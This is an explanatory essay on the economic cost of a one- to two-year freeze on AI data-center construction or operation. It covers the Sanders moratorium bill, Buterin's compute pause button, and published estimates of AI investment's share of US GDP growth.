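# The macroeconomic cost of freezing AI investment and data-center operations

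## What a freeze would stop and how its cost is measured

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, with the power and cooling they need. Companies use data centers to train AI models and run them for customers. Both take enormous computing power, or "compute", so people who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe have proposed slowing it down by restricting data centers. Some want governments to stop construction of new ones, while others want governments to switch off most of those already running. "Freeze" here means either or both of these measures, lasting one to two years. A freeze would be expensive, but almost all the published figures relevant to its cost come from economists who were studying something else, usually how the AI boom affects growth or how much damage a bust would do.

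On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in late 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and a leading American advocate of a halt, was asked whether he was aware that to "stop all AI data centers tomorrow" would send the US economy into an immediate recession. *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him as replying "Maybe they should have thought about that" and "Reap what you sow," the first referring to the massive sums put into a technology whose own makers say it could be very dangerous.

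Bolt (2026), in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, presented the exchange as an admission on the conservative site Townhall. In the words Tangermann quotes, Sanders agreed that AI has a significant effect on the American economy and did not dispute the premise, but he did not say whether a recession would follow or how deep it would be. The question was also ambiguous, because stopping a data center can mean no longer building it or no longer running it, and an economist would have to know which before answering.

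### Buterin's pause button

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a fallback far more drastic than a building ban. His essay *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", calls for speeding up the technologies that protect people ahead of those that can hurt them. For AI, he preferred legal liability, which would make the people who use, deploy or develop a harmful system pay for the damage. He would turn to the hardware only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He would then want the capability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years "at a critical period". He thinks people could prepare a great deal in that time if they worked with wartime urgency.

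In one version of the scheme, manufacturers would fit a trusted chip into each new piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not refer to particular machines, so the signers could not shut down one data center while leaving another running. Buterin wanted this all-or-nothing property because he expected governments to exempt their own armed forces from any shutdown that relied on law alone. The scheme would not cover laptops or other consumer devices.

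A government that had to ration compute would presumably cut the least valuable uses first and spare, say, a hospital's diagnostic system. Buterin's scheme would not allow that choice, which would make a shutdown more costly. It would stop all uses on industrial hardware, valuable or trivial, and leave only the 1 to 10 percent of compute beyond its reach.

Buterin argues that having a pause button would do little harm to developers until somebody used it. The direct cost would indeed be small, since the scheme requires only a chip and a weekly signature. But his argument leaves out the lenders and shareholders who pay for data centers, who would have to allow for the chance of an order that stopped their income for two years. Buterin calls both liability and the pause button "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

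In December 2025, Sanders called for a halt to data-center construction. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that Buterin replied on X that building the emergency control would be more useful than slowing AI immediately, and that policy should distinguish huge data centers from small, decentralized systems. They disagree partly about timing, since Sanders would accept a cost now, while Buterin would postpone most of it, perhaps permanently, and accept a much larger one if the warning signs appeared.

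### Investment freeze and operating shutdown

An investment freeze stops new AI capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on AI chips, servers, networking, data-center buildings and their power supply. Existing data centers keep running, so a country can keep all its existing services. An operating shutdown switches off existing data centers. A long shutdown would also stop most new AI investment, since few firms would buy chips they could not turn on.

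Senator Bernie Sanders's own bill is an investment freeze, since it would not switch off data centers that are already running. His office presented it on 25 March 2026, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, forbids the construction or upgrading of AI data centers to "commence or proceed", which would halt half-finished projects as well as block new ones. The ban on upgrades would also prevent owners from filling existing buildings with newer chips, but the bill does not specify whether replacing a worn-out server counts as an upgrade.

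The bill defines an AI data center broadly, as any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts with densely powered server racks or liquid cooling, even if its computers aren't used for AI. The bill would also bar exports of chips and computers for AI use to countries without comparable laws, so the cost would include American chip companies' lost foreign sales. The moratorium has no fixed length. It would end only after Congress had expressly lifted it and had passed laws on the approval of AI products, on jobs and the sharing of AI wealth, and on data centers' effects on electricity bills, the climate and local communities. A length of one to two years is therefore an assumption about how fast Congress would act, and Congress might take longer.

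*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes the June companion bill in the same terms: no new data centers and no expansion of old ones. The Associated Press thought the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). States have gone further. By August 2026, New York had passed a moratorium on new data centers and fourteen other states had considered restrictions, according to WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. In the November midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data-center development, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. A ban in one state costs the country less than the same ban nationwide, because builders can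 move to another state.

Buterin's pause button, if anyone pressed it, would be an operating shutdown, and a worldwide one.

Other proposals fit neither description. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough" and proposes a "hardwired" pause, which he worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. These would also replace the AI chips now in use. Krueger says the plan would not tank the US economy. That is plausible for chip factories, builders and users of AI services, since all three would still have business. It is less obvious for the companies that own the chips that would be replaced, many of which they bought recently with borrowed money.

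*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends restricting research directly, through a hard cap on the compute that AI companies may use for internal research and development, a progressive tax on such use below the cap, and a limit on the size of single training runs. The post calls data-center moratoriums unattractive on their own. Under a research cap, construction and customer services could continue, though companies would presumably order fewer chips if they could not use them for research. Sanders has widened his demands. In a Senate speech in early December, Giella reports, he asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The cost of such a pause would depend on whether Congress enforced it by restricting buildings, chips or research.

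### The size of the buildout

An investment freeze would interrupt American spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. The best recent estimate, from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), puts this spending at about 2½ percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That already exceeds the telecom and fiber buildout of the late 1990s.

Some of this spending is on servers for non-AI uses such as payrolls and web pages, which companies were buying long before the AI boom. To isolate the boom, Furman counts only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. That excess reached 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, or about $440 billion a year on the roughly $34 trillion GDP that his figures imply. A national investment freeze would probably stop an amount between that excess and the total. A narrow order aimed only at AI would stop an amount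 closer to the excess, while the Senate bill, which also covers large, dense sites that do no AI work, would stop an amount closer to the total.

Neither figure is the cost of a freeze. They measure spending, and the economy can lose less than the spending that stops, or more.

### How to read the numbers

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually add it up from the side of the buyers:

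GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose households in a small country spend $70, firms invest $20, the government buys $15 and foreigners buy $10 of exports. If $15 of these purchases came from abroad, GDP is $115 minus $15, or $100. A new data center adds to GDP as investment, minus the value of its imported parts. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption. A law firm's subscription is not counted separately because it is an input whose value is already included in the price of the firm's legal advice.

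The level of GDP is how much an economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is how fast that amount changes. An economy of 100 that grows by 2 percent a year would reach 102 and then 104. If a freeze makes it 1 percent smaller than it would have been in both years, it reaches about 101 and 103 instead. Growth falls to 1 percent in the first year and returns to 2 percent in the second, so the second year's growth rate doesn't show that the country is still producing 1 percent less than it could have. At the present size of the US economy, that 1 percent is about $340 billion in each year.

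The same distinction explains why the importance of steady investment doesn't show up in growth figures until the investment stops. If companies spend $840 billion on data centers both this year and next, the spending adds nothing to next year's growth because it has not changed. If they spend nothing next year, the entire domestic part of this year's spending is subtracted from that year's growth.

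Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse when the quantity is already a percentage. If unemployment rises from 4 to 5 percent, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 25 percent. Similarly, if normal growth is 2 percent, a freeze that cut growth "by half" would lower it to 1 percent, while one that cut it "by half a percentage point" would lower it to 1.5 percent.

The US government publishes quarterly GDP growth at an annualized rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's rate for four quarters. If GDP shrinks by 1 percent from one quarter to the next, the published figure is a fall of about 3.9 percent. A sudden freeze would do most of its damage in the first quarter or two, so the first published figure would be about four times the actual percentage drop in output.

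Nominal figures are in the prices of the day, while real figures remove the effect of inflation. If data-center spending rises from $100 billion to $110 billion but everything the builders buy costs 10 percent more, nominal investment has grown by 10 percent and real investment has not grown. Furman's $840 billion is nominal. Growth rates in the news are nearly always real, and the usual rule of thumb for a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. The official American arbiters look at a wider set of data, including jobs and incomes. If normal growth is 2 percent, a freeze would have to cut a year's growth by more than two percentage points before the economy shrank over that year.

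The counterfactual is what the economy would have done without the event, once prices, interest rates and spending had adjusted. Suppose a canceled data center puts 100 electricians out of work and 60 of them find other jobs within a few months. After that, 40 are still out of work because of the cancellation, although counting the canceled contracts would give a loss of 100.

Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, to compare the buildout with a simulated economy in which data-center spending stayed on its old trend. He estimated that the extra spending, equal to 1.3 percent of GDP, raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The increase was smaller than the spending because most of the equipment is imported and because, in the model, the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Including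 the rise in share prices brings the estimated increase in GDP to about 0.6 percent.

Furman cautions that this is one model and "not the definitive truth". He also left out any productivity gains from using AI. His results are therefore relevant to an investment freeze, in which AI services continue, but of little use for assessing an operating shutdown, in which losing those services could be the largest cost.

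### Where the costs arise

A freeze costs money through several channels, which overlap:

- Investment spending. Orders for chips, servers and networking equipment stop, and the suppliers' own spending falls in turn.
- Construction. Building workers lose jobs, and the towns around the sites lose business and tax revenue.
- Share prices and debt. Shareholders who feel poorer spend less, and lenders may not get their money back, above all in an operating shutdown, when data centers earn nothing.
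- Foreign suppliers. Countries that make chips and servers lose export sales.
- AI services. An operating shutdown takes away tools that people and firms already use, while an investment freeze makes computing power scarcer and delays the productivity gains that more of it would have brought.

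## How much of United States growth comes from AI investment

Published estimates of AI investment's contribution to United States growth range from almost none to almost all of it. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software supplied 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, as Gizmodo reported. Both figures come from national accounting, and neither measures how much growth a freeze would destroy. They differ mainly because Hatzius subtracted imports and Furman did not.

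### How a category contributes to growth

In letters, GDP = C + I + G + X − M: consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If firms spend more on one kind of investment and nothing else changes, GDP rises by the same number of dollars. The contribution of that category to growth, in percentage points, is therefore roughly

contribution ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of the category

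A category of spending that makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows by 20 percent in a year adds 0.8 percentage points to GDP growth. If GDP was $100 last year, companies' spending on the category rose from $4 to $4.80, and the extra 80 cents is 0.8 percent of GDP.

Now suppose that three-quarters of the extra purchases come from abroad. Investment (I) still rises by 80 cents, but imports (M) rise by 60 cents, so GDP grows by only 20 cents, a contribution of 0.2 percentage points. If the whole economy grew by 2 percent that year, the category would account for 10 percent of growth, compared with 40 percent if an economist ignored imports. Subtracting imports only removes foreign goods already included in C, I and G, and does not mean that imports shrink the economy.

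Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in their note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, calculate a category's contribution to quarterly GDP growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its real growth over the quarter, and then by four to get an annual rate. They also add a small correction for compounding. When GDP is growing at 2.1 percent a year, the correction is less than 0.02 percentage points for the entire economy, so the calculation without it is good enough for checking a headline.

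The contributions of all the categories in GDP add up to its growth rate. A category's "share of growth" is its contribution divided by that rate, so the share can change sharply when growth is slow. A category that adds half a percentage point accounts for a quarter of growth when GDP grows by 2 percent and all of it when GDP grows by 0.5 percent, even though companies bought just as much extra equipment in both years.

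### Estimates that leave imports in

Furman posted his calculation on X in September 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Furman's two categories made up only 4 percent of GDP but grew so fast that, without their contribution, the economy would have expanded at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent. Together, the 92 percent and 0.1 percent figures imply total growth of roughly 1¼ percent a year, of which the two categories supplied a little over one percentage point.

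Technology's share of growth in the first half of 2025 was so high partly because total growth was low, and total growth has since been revised up. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts current official growth rates of 0.1 percent for the first quarter of 2025 and 4 percent for the second, or about 2 percent on average. If the revisions left technology's contribution roughly unchanged, it would now be a little over half of growth.

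Furman's 92 percent figure has been repeated more widely than the caveat he attached to it. He reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more, and "in very rough terms" that might have made up about half of what the boom added. By his guess, the economy would still have grown without the boom, but by somewhat over half a percentage point less.

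*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers more categories and a longer period. It includes hardware, software, research and development, and data centers, and compares the current boom with the dot-com years. Gizmodo reports the result as 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2025, although the abstract describes the first nine months of the year. Official contributions for investment categories include imported goods, so this estimate does too. It is still far below Furman's, probably mostly because of the third quarter, when GDP grew at 4.3 percent while growth in technology investment slowed to about 5 percent.

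### Estimates that subtract imports

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy used the same two categories as Furman but subtracted technology imports, which makes their estimate the most direct comparison with Furman's. In the first quarter of 2025, American investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 104 percent, and imports of computers and their parts rose at 236 percent. Subtracting the imports cut the contribution to growth from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third.

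Those figures come to about 28 percent of growth for the half-year that Furman studied, compared with his figure of 92 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues put the average over nine months at around 20 percent, though dividing their three contributions by the three growth rates they used gives closer to 15 percent. They also cite the research firm Evercore ISI, which got similar results for the first half of 2025 when it subtracted imports, and 70 percent when it did not. Consumer spending contributed more than technology in all three quarters, and much more in the last two.

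Their first quarter also shows why shares of growth can mislead. In the data they used, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent, so a positive contribution of 0.3 points works out to minus 50 percent of growth, which is meaningless.

Goldman Sachs's estimates are lower still. In September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), its analysts estimated that AI had added $45 billion to officially measured GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. They thought the official accounts missed much of AI's contribution. When they started from company revenues and removed price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment produced abroad, they got $160 billion, or about 0.3 points a year.

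Hatzius's "basically zero" is based on imports. In an interview quoted by Futurism, he said that most AI equipment comes from abroad, so its effect on growth is "much smaller than is often perceived". His colleague Joseph Briggs suggested that the popular account was so intuitive that people felt little need to look deeper. A year after the first estimate, the bank had barely changed its estimate. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts the current net contribution to measured growth at about 0.1 point.

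Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* concedes that Goldman's position is perhaps the consensus among more sophisticated observers, but argues that it misses part of the picture. That complaint is reasonable. Carpinelli and colleagues note that statisticians may record some AI servers as inputs used up in production when they should count as investment. An American chip designer may also earn a large profit on a chip made in a foreign factory, and if the accounts do not fully record that profit as an export of services, they understate American output. Both errors would make the true contribution larger than the measured one, which fits the gap between Goldman's $45 billion and $160 billion figures, but neither would bring it anywhere near 92 percent.

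Soto and colleagues added up investment in software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and peripherals, then subtracted net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. The trade data do not separate data-center servers from students' laptops, so the team scaled the imports down by the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods. This adjustment is rough because it assumes that computers divide between firms and households in the same proportion as imported goods in general.

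According to figures in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, AI-related spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. In the last quarter of 2025, it contributed only 0.14 points, because imports offset 0.61 of the 0.75 points it would otherwise have added.

Much of the swing between winter and spring probably comes from timing rather than from a change in companies' interest in AI. A server can cross the border in one quarter and enter a data center in the next. When it arrives, the accounts record it as an import and as an addition to inventories, but these estimates leave out inventories. The net contribution therefore looks too small in the quarter when the server arrives and too large in the quarter when a company installs it. This makes a single quarter weak evidence in either direction,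 and Soto and colleagues stress how much the net effect varies.

The figures for the first quarter of 2026 have shifted in another way. In *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, on the blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn quotes the same Federal Reserve estimate as 0.63 points out of growth of 1.6 percent. By October the official growth rate for that quarter was 2.5 percent, according to *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). AI's share of growth that quarter is 39, 35 or 29 percent, depending on which pair of figures a writer uses.

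A comparison over a full year avoids most of the timing problems. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley of the Dutch bank ING calculated AI's share of growth for the year to the second quarter of 2026 in three ways. All information-processing equipment, software and data-center construction made up 50 percent of growth. Replacing the broad equipment category with computers and peripherals lowered the share to 44 percent, and then subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors lowered it to 36 percent. Knightley considers the last figure the fairest but suspects it is still a little high because some of the technology has nothing to do with AI, so he settles on about a third.

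Knightley's estimate is much higher than Goldman's 0.1 point, although both subtract imports. This is partly because he attributes most of the growth in software to AI. His price adjustment may also raise the estimate. He converted the dollar value of imports into real terms with a price index for electronic components, and chip prices had surged. Removing a larger price rise leaves less growth in real imports to subtract, so more of the boom counts as American output.

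### The third quarter of 2026

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 percent over the three months, up from an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter. This is the latest official estimate, published in November in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The advance estimate in October was 3.4 percent. The bureau attributed the upward revision mainly to investment and consumer spending.

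The October release had already shown that growth was lopsided. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that business investment rose at a 12.7 percent rate, with computers and related equipment up 37.4 percent and software up 9.6 percent, while housing investment fell 3.3 percent. Consumer spending added 2.5 percentage points to growth. Trade subtracted 3.3 points as imports surged and exports fell, though AI hardware accounted for only part of that.

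Commentators often prefer a narrower measure, real final sales to private domestic purchasers, which grew at 5.8 percent. It adds consumer spending to private fixed investment and leaves out government, inventories and trade. Economists like it because it is steadier than GDP. But it doesn't subtract imports, so it counts every imported server at full value, and an AI boom that relies on foreign hardware will make it overstate the strength of American production. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports a running forecast of 2.9 percent for both measures in the fourth quarter.

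Chinn also split third-quarter growth into AI and non-AI parts by comparing investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that their contributions were about equal in size after the November revision raised both. Since imports are subtracted, the net contribution was close to zero, even though computer investment was soaring. The calculation leaves out the building of data centers and power stations, which is largely domestic work, so the true figure is probably somewhat above zero. It also subtracts semiconductors that end up in cars and appliances.

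In August, Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* found much the same pattern for earlier quarters, except the second quarter of 2026. Official data on final sales of computers, which count sales to American buyers plus net exports, show a similar pattern. These sales subtracted 0.31 percentage points from growth in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.09 in the first quarter of 2026, then added 0.37 in the second, according to *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

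| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Left in | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D, data centers | Left in | 39% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Subtracted | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points; about 20% of growth |
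| Goldman Sachs, in Fortune | 2022 to 2025 | AI only | Subtracted | 0.1 point a year as measured; 0.3 by its own reckoning |
| Hatzius, in Gizmodo | 2025 | AI only | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | AI only | Subtracted | About 0.1 point |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Computers, software, data centers, power facilities | Subtracted in part | 0.14 points |
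| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers, power facilities | Subtracted in part | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Subtracted | 36% of growth (44–50% with imports left in) |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Subtracted | About zero |

Estimates that subtract imports are the better guide to the effect of a freeze, because a freeze that stopped companies from buying foreign servers would also stop those imports. Most of these estimates fall between zero and three-quarters of a percentage point of annual growth.

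### Software and ordinary computers

All of these economists had to guess which spending was on AI, because the national accounts have no line for it. Some categories are clearly too broad. Knightley notes that information-processing equipment, which Furman used, includes medical instruments and photocopiers. In the headline of Lichtenberg's article, "data centers" refers to all of this equipment and all business software.

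Software is the bigger problem because American firms spend roughly three times as much on it as on computers, so even modest growth in software makes a large contribution. In Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for the first half of 2025, software supplied nearly half of the technology boost to investment, and computers about two-fifths. According to FRED, computers and peripherals alone contributed 0.48 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.38 in the second, before subtracting imports. That averages 0.43 points in a period when data centers were said to be driving all of the economy's growth.

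Some of the software is AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI model producers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But payroll programs and new versions of hospital booking systems also count as software investment. An investment freeze would still allow people to write software, though it would make some AI products less worthwhile to develop. An estimate that includes all software therefore covers a good deal of spending that would continue.

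The computer category also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as office computers. The research group Epoch AI separates the two much as Furman isolated the boom, by attributing to AI only the computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. As a check, it compared the growth in computer investment since mid-2023 with imports of AI chips and with the American sales of the chip designer Nvidia, and found that they moved closely together. Epoch AI also counts data-center construction and its own estimate of networking equipment.

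The method is sensible, but its accuracy depends on what firms would otherwise have bought. If they are putting off new office computers to pay for AI, ordinary spending has fallen below its old trend and the method attributes too little to AI. If they are replacing old laptops unusually fast, it attributes too much. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable as years pass, because other changes also affect the gap between the trend and actual spending.

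Changing prices add a subtler distortion. Economists often add up inflation-adjusted spending on computers and software as though a dollar of each were equivalent. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) warns against this because import prices for computers and peripherals had risen about 15 percent faster than software prices in a year. When relative prices shift that much, simple addition gives each part the wrong weight, and the error grows over longer periods.

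### Why subtracting a contribution is not a counterfactual

Even if economists established that AI investment, after subtracting imports, had contributed half a percentage point to growth of 2 percent, the economy would not necessarily have grown by 1.5 percent without it. Chinn calls this kind of calculation a "mechanical decomposition". It divides up what people actually bought, but without the AI boom they would have bought other things.

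Without the AI boom, other investment would have replaced some of the missing AI investment. Data centers compete with other borrowers, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes lower housing investment as offsetting, for now, their upward pressure on interest rates. Suppose housing makes up 4 percent of GDP and shrank by 3 percent during the boom, but would have grown by 2 percent without it. By the contribution formula, housing alone would have added back 0.2 points of GDP growth.

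Other effects go the opposite way. A contractor who earns good money building data centers may buy a truck, which the accounts record as consumption. Shareholders who feel richer because of AI may take more holidays. An estimate of AI investment's contribution leaves out this spending, although some of it would disappear if the boom ended. Furman tried to account for such reactions in his simulation, which put the buildout's own effect at about 0.3 percent of GDP.

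Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, and Chinn observes that the wider effects of buying foreign hardware may also be small because the United States has few domestic substitutes for it. Few American factories lose business when a company cancels an order for imported servers, but local contractors lose work at once if it cancels the building that would have held them.

These estimates also should not be read as the cost of a freeze, because they measure the effect of rising AI spending, and a freeze would remove most of that spending. In the earlier example, a category at 4 percent of GDP grew by 20 percent and added 0.2 points to growth after imports. If a government stopped that spending altogether, it would subtract 4 points from growth before imports, or 1 point after imports if three-quarters of the purchases came from abroad. The 1-point loss is five times the earlier gain, and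 it is only the first-round effect, before interest rates, wages or plans have had time to change.

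## What happens to total output when the spending stops

Stopping AI investment would immediately remove its American-made part from GDP. The final loss would depend on how households, other firms and the Federal Reserve reacted. Economists have estimated these reactions for the AI boom and for a bust, most thoroughly in a simulation Furman published in November 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommends it for a "more general equilibrium view", meaning one that lets all markets adjust.

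### Furman's simulation

Furman used FRB/US, the model the Fed's staff have used to make forecasts and analyze policy since 1996. It has 284 equations describing households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. The staff estimated about 60 of the equations from decades of data.

Furman models the boom as data-center spending above its old trend, starting in mid-2024 and reaching 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that 75 percent of this spending goes to imports. The import share is close to 90 percent for computers and 80 percent for communications equipment, but only about 10 percent for construction. So about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 goes to foreign producers and about 0.3 to American ones. He notes that the trade data suggest an even higher import share, which would make the boom's effect on GDP smaller.

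He also had to choose how people form expectations and how the Fed behaves. Households and firms in his simulation extrapolate from past data, so they do not react in advance to what AI might do later. The Fed follows an "inertial" rule, which means that it moves gradually toward the interest rate that inflation and output call for. In the usual version of the rule,

interest rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × the rate that conditions call for

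Suppose the appropriate interest rate fell by one percentage point and stayed there. The Fed would have cut its rate by 0.15 points after one quarter, about half a point after a year and about three-quarters of a point after two years. A freeze could take effect in a day, so the rate cuts would lag well behind it.

Under these assumptions, the buildout alone raises GDP by 0.3 percent and lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. With share prices included, GDP rises by 0.6 percent and the unemployment rate falls by about 0.3 points.

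In the model, a bust has roughly the opposite effects of a boom, but they happen faster. Furman estimates that if the data-center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". Growth of 2 percent a year, for example, would fall to 1.5 percent and then recover to 1.75 percent. With GDP at $34 trillion, output would be about $170 billion lower in the first year and, because that loss persists, $255 billion lower in the second.

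Furman doubts how far this prediction can be trusted. Later that month, in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, Furman (2026) wrote that if the AI boom hides a big problem, he would expect to find it in the financial system, and that this kind of danger is hard to capture with the modeling he had done. He still thinks a crisis like that of 2008 is unlikely, partly because the lenders behind the buildout have borrowed far less relative to their capital than the firms that failed then. But he also says the risks are growing as companies pay for more of the buildout with debt.

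### The multiplier and the interest-rate offset

When a company pays American contractors $100 million for a data center, the contractors and their workers save part of the money, pay taxes and buy some imports. Suppose they spend the remaining $40 million on American goods and services. The people who receive that money spend 40 percent of it in turn, or $16 million, and so on. The total comes to

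$100 million ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ $167 million

The multiplier is the ratio of total spending to the original spending, here 1.67. If the company cancels the building, the same chain runs in reverse, and the economy loses $167 million of demand.

Furman's results imply a smaller multiplier of roughly one, since American-made investment equal to about 0.3 percent of GDP raised GDP by about the same amount. The contractors' workers still spend their wages in the model, but higher interest rates discourage about as much spending elsewhere. He explains that the boom arrived when inflation was above the Fed's target and the Fed already considered the economy to be at full employment. With few idle workers to hire, extra orders push up prices as well as output, and the Fed raises rates to hold prices down.

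*Fed's Goolsbee Says AI Data Centers Look Like 'Old-Fashioned Overheating'* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, also sees signs of overheating in the boom. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) explains that heavy investment tends to raise the "neutral" interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. A freeze would presumably lower that rate again, so the Fed would have to cut rates just to avoid holding the economy back.

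A freeze would be offset less than the boom was if the Fed was slow to cut interest rates, or if households and firms did not want to borrow more when it did.

### What AI spending has crowded out

If a freeze released money and workers, much of the recovery in demand would have to come from investment that the AI boom had displaced. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) argues that the boom has displaced a great deal of investment. When the economy is near full employment, a surge of private borrowing crowds out other investment in the same way as government deficits, which economists more often blame. AI companies compete for funds, interest rates rise, and other borrowers drop out.

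High interest rates do little to discourage AI companies. Krugman points out that AI chips lose their value quickly, so interest is a small part of the cost of owning them. It is a much larger part of the cost of a house or office block that will stand for fifty years, so higher rates mainly affect buildings. AI companies also outbid other industries for electricity and memory chips. Carollo and colleagues found that memory-chip prices had climbed, and Krugman notes that this hurts makers of cars and personal computers.

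Other investment has shrunk. According to Furman, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Adjusted for costs, nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent over the past year. Factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. Housing investment has fallen below investment in data centers and other information-processing hardware, according to *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* (Ma, 2026).

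The fall in other investment, 0.7 percent of GDP, is a little over half the size of the AI boom, but the boom didn't necessarily cause all of the fall. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, an analysis for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens had already found business investment outside AI shrinking when the boom was much smaller. He blamed mainly tariffs, deportations, doubts about the Fed's independence and upward pressure on interest rates from tax cuts. Some of the decline in factory building also follows an earlier surge in construction of subsidized chip plants. A freeze would not remove these causes, so it would not bring back all the lost investment.

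### How fast workers and money could move

A reader asked Matthew Yglesias, who writes the policy newsletter Slow Boring, whether an internationally agreed AI slowdown would burst the AI bubble and tank the economy. His reply in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) makes much the same objection as Chinn to subtracting data-center construction from growth. An earlier Slow Boring post, *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy*, says that other sectors would have used much of the capital now going into data centers.

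This is a good objection to the claim that the economy would not have grown without AI, but it is less reassuring about a freeze. After a freeze, other industries would have to hire the workers and borrow the money all at once, whereas without the boom they would have had more than two years to do so.

Some workers could find other work quickly. According to Axios, employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, told Goolsbee that nobody could hire heating and air-conditioning technicians because data centers were hiring them all. A technician who lost that work in a freeze could be repairing a school's boiler within weeks. An engineer who designs cooling for racks of AI chips has fewer alternatives, and a half-built data center can't easily be converted into apartments.

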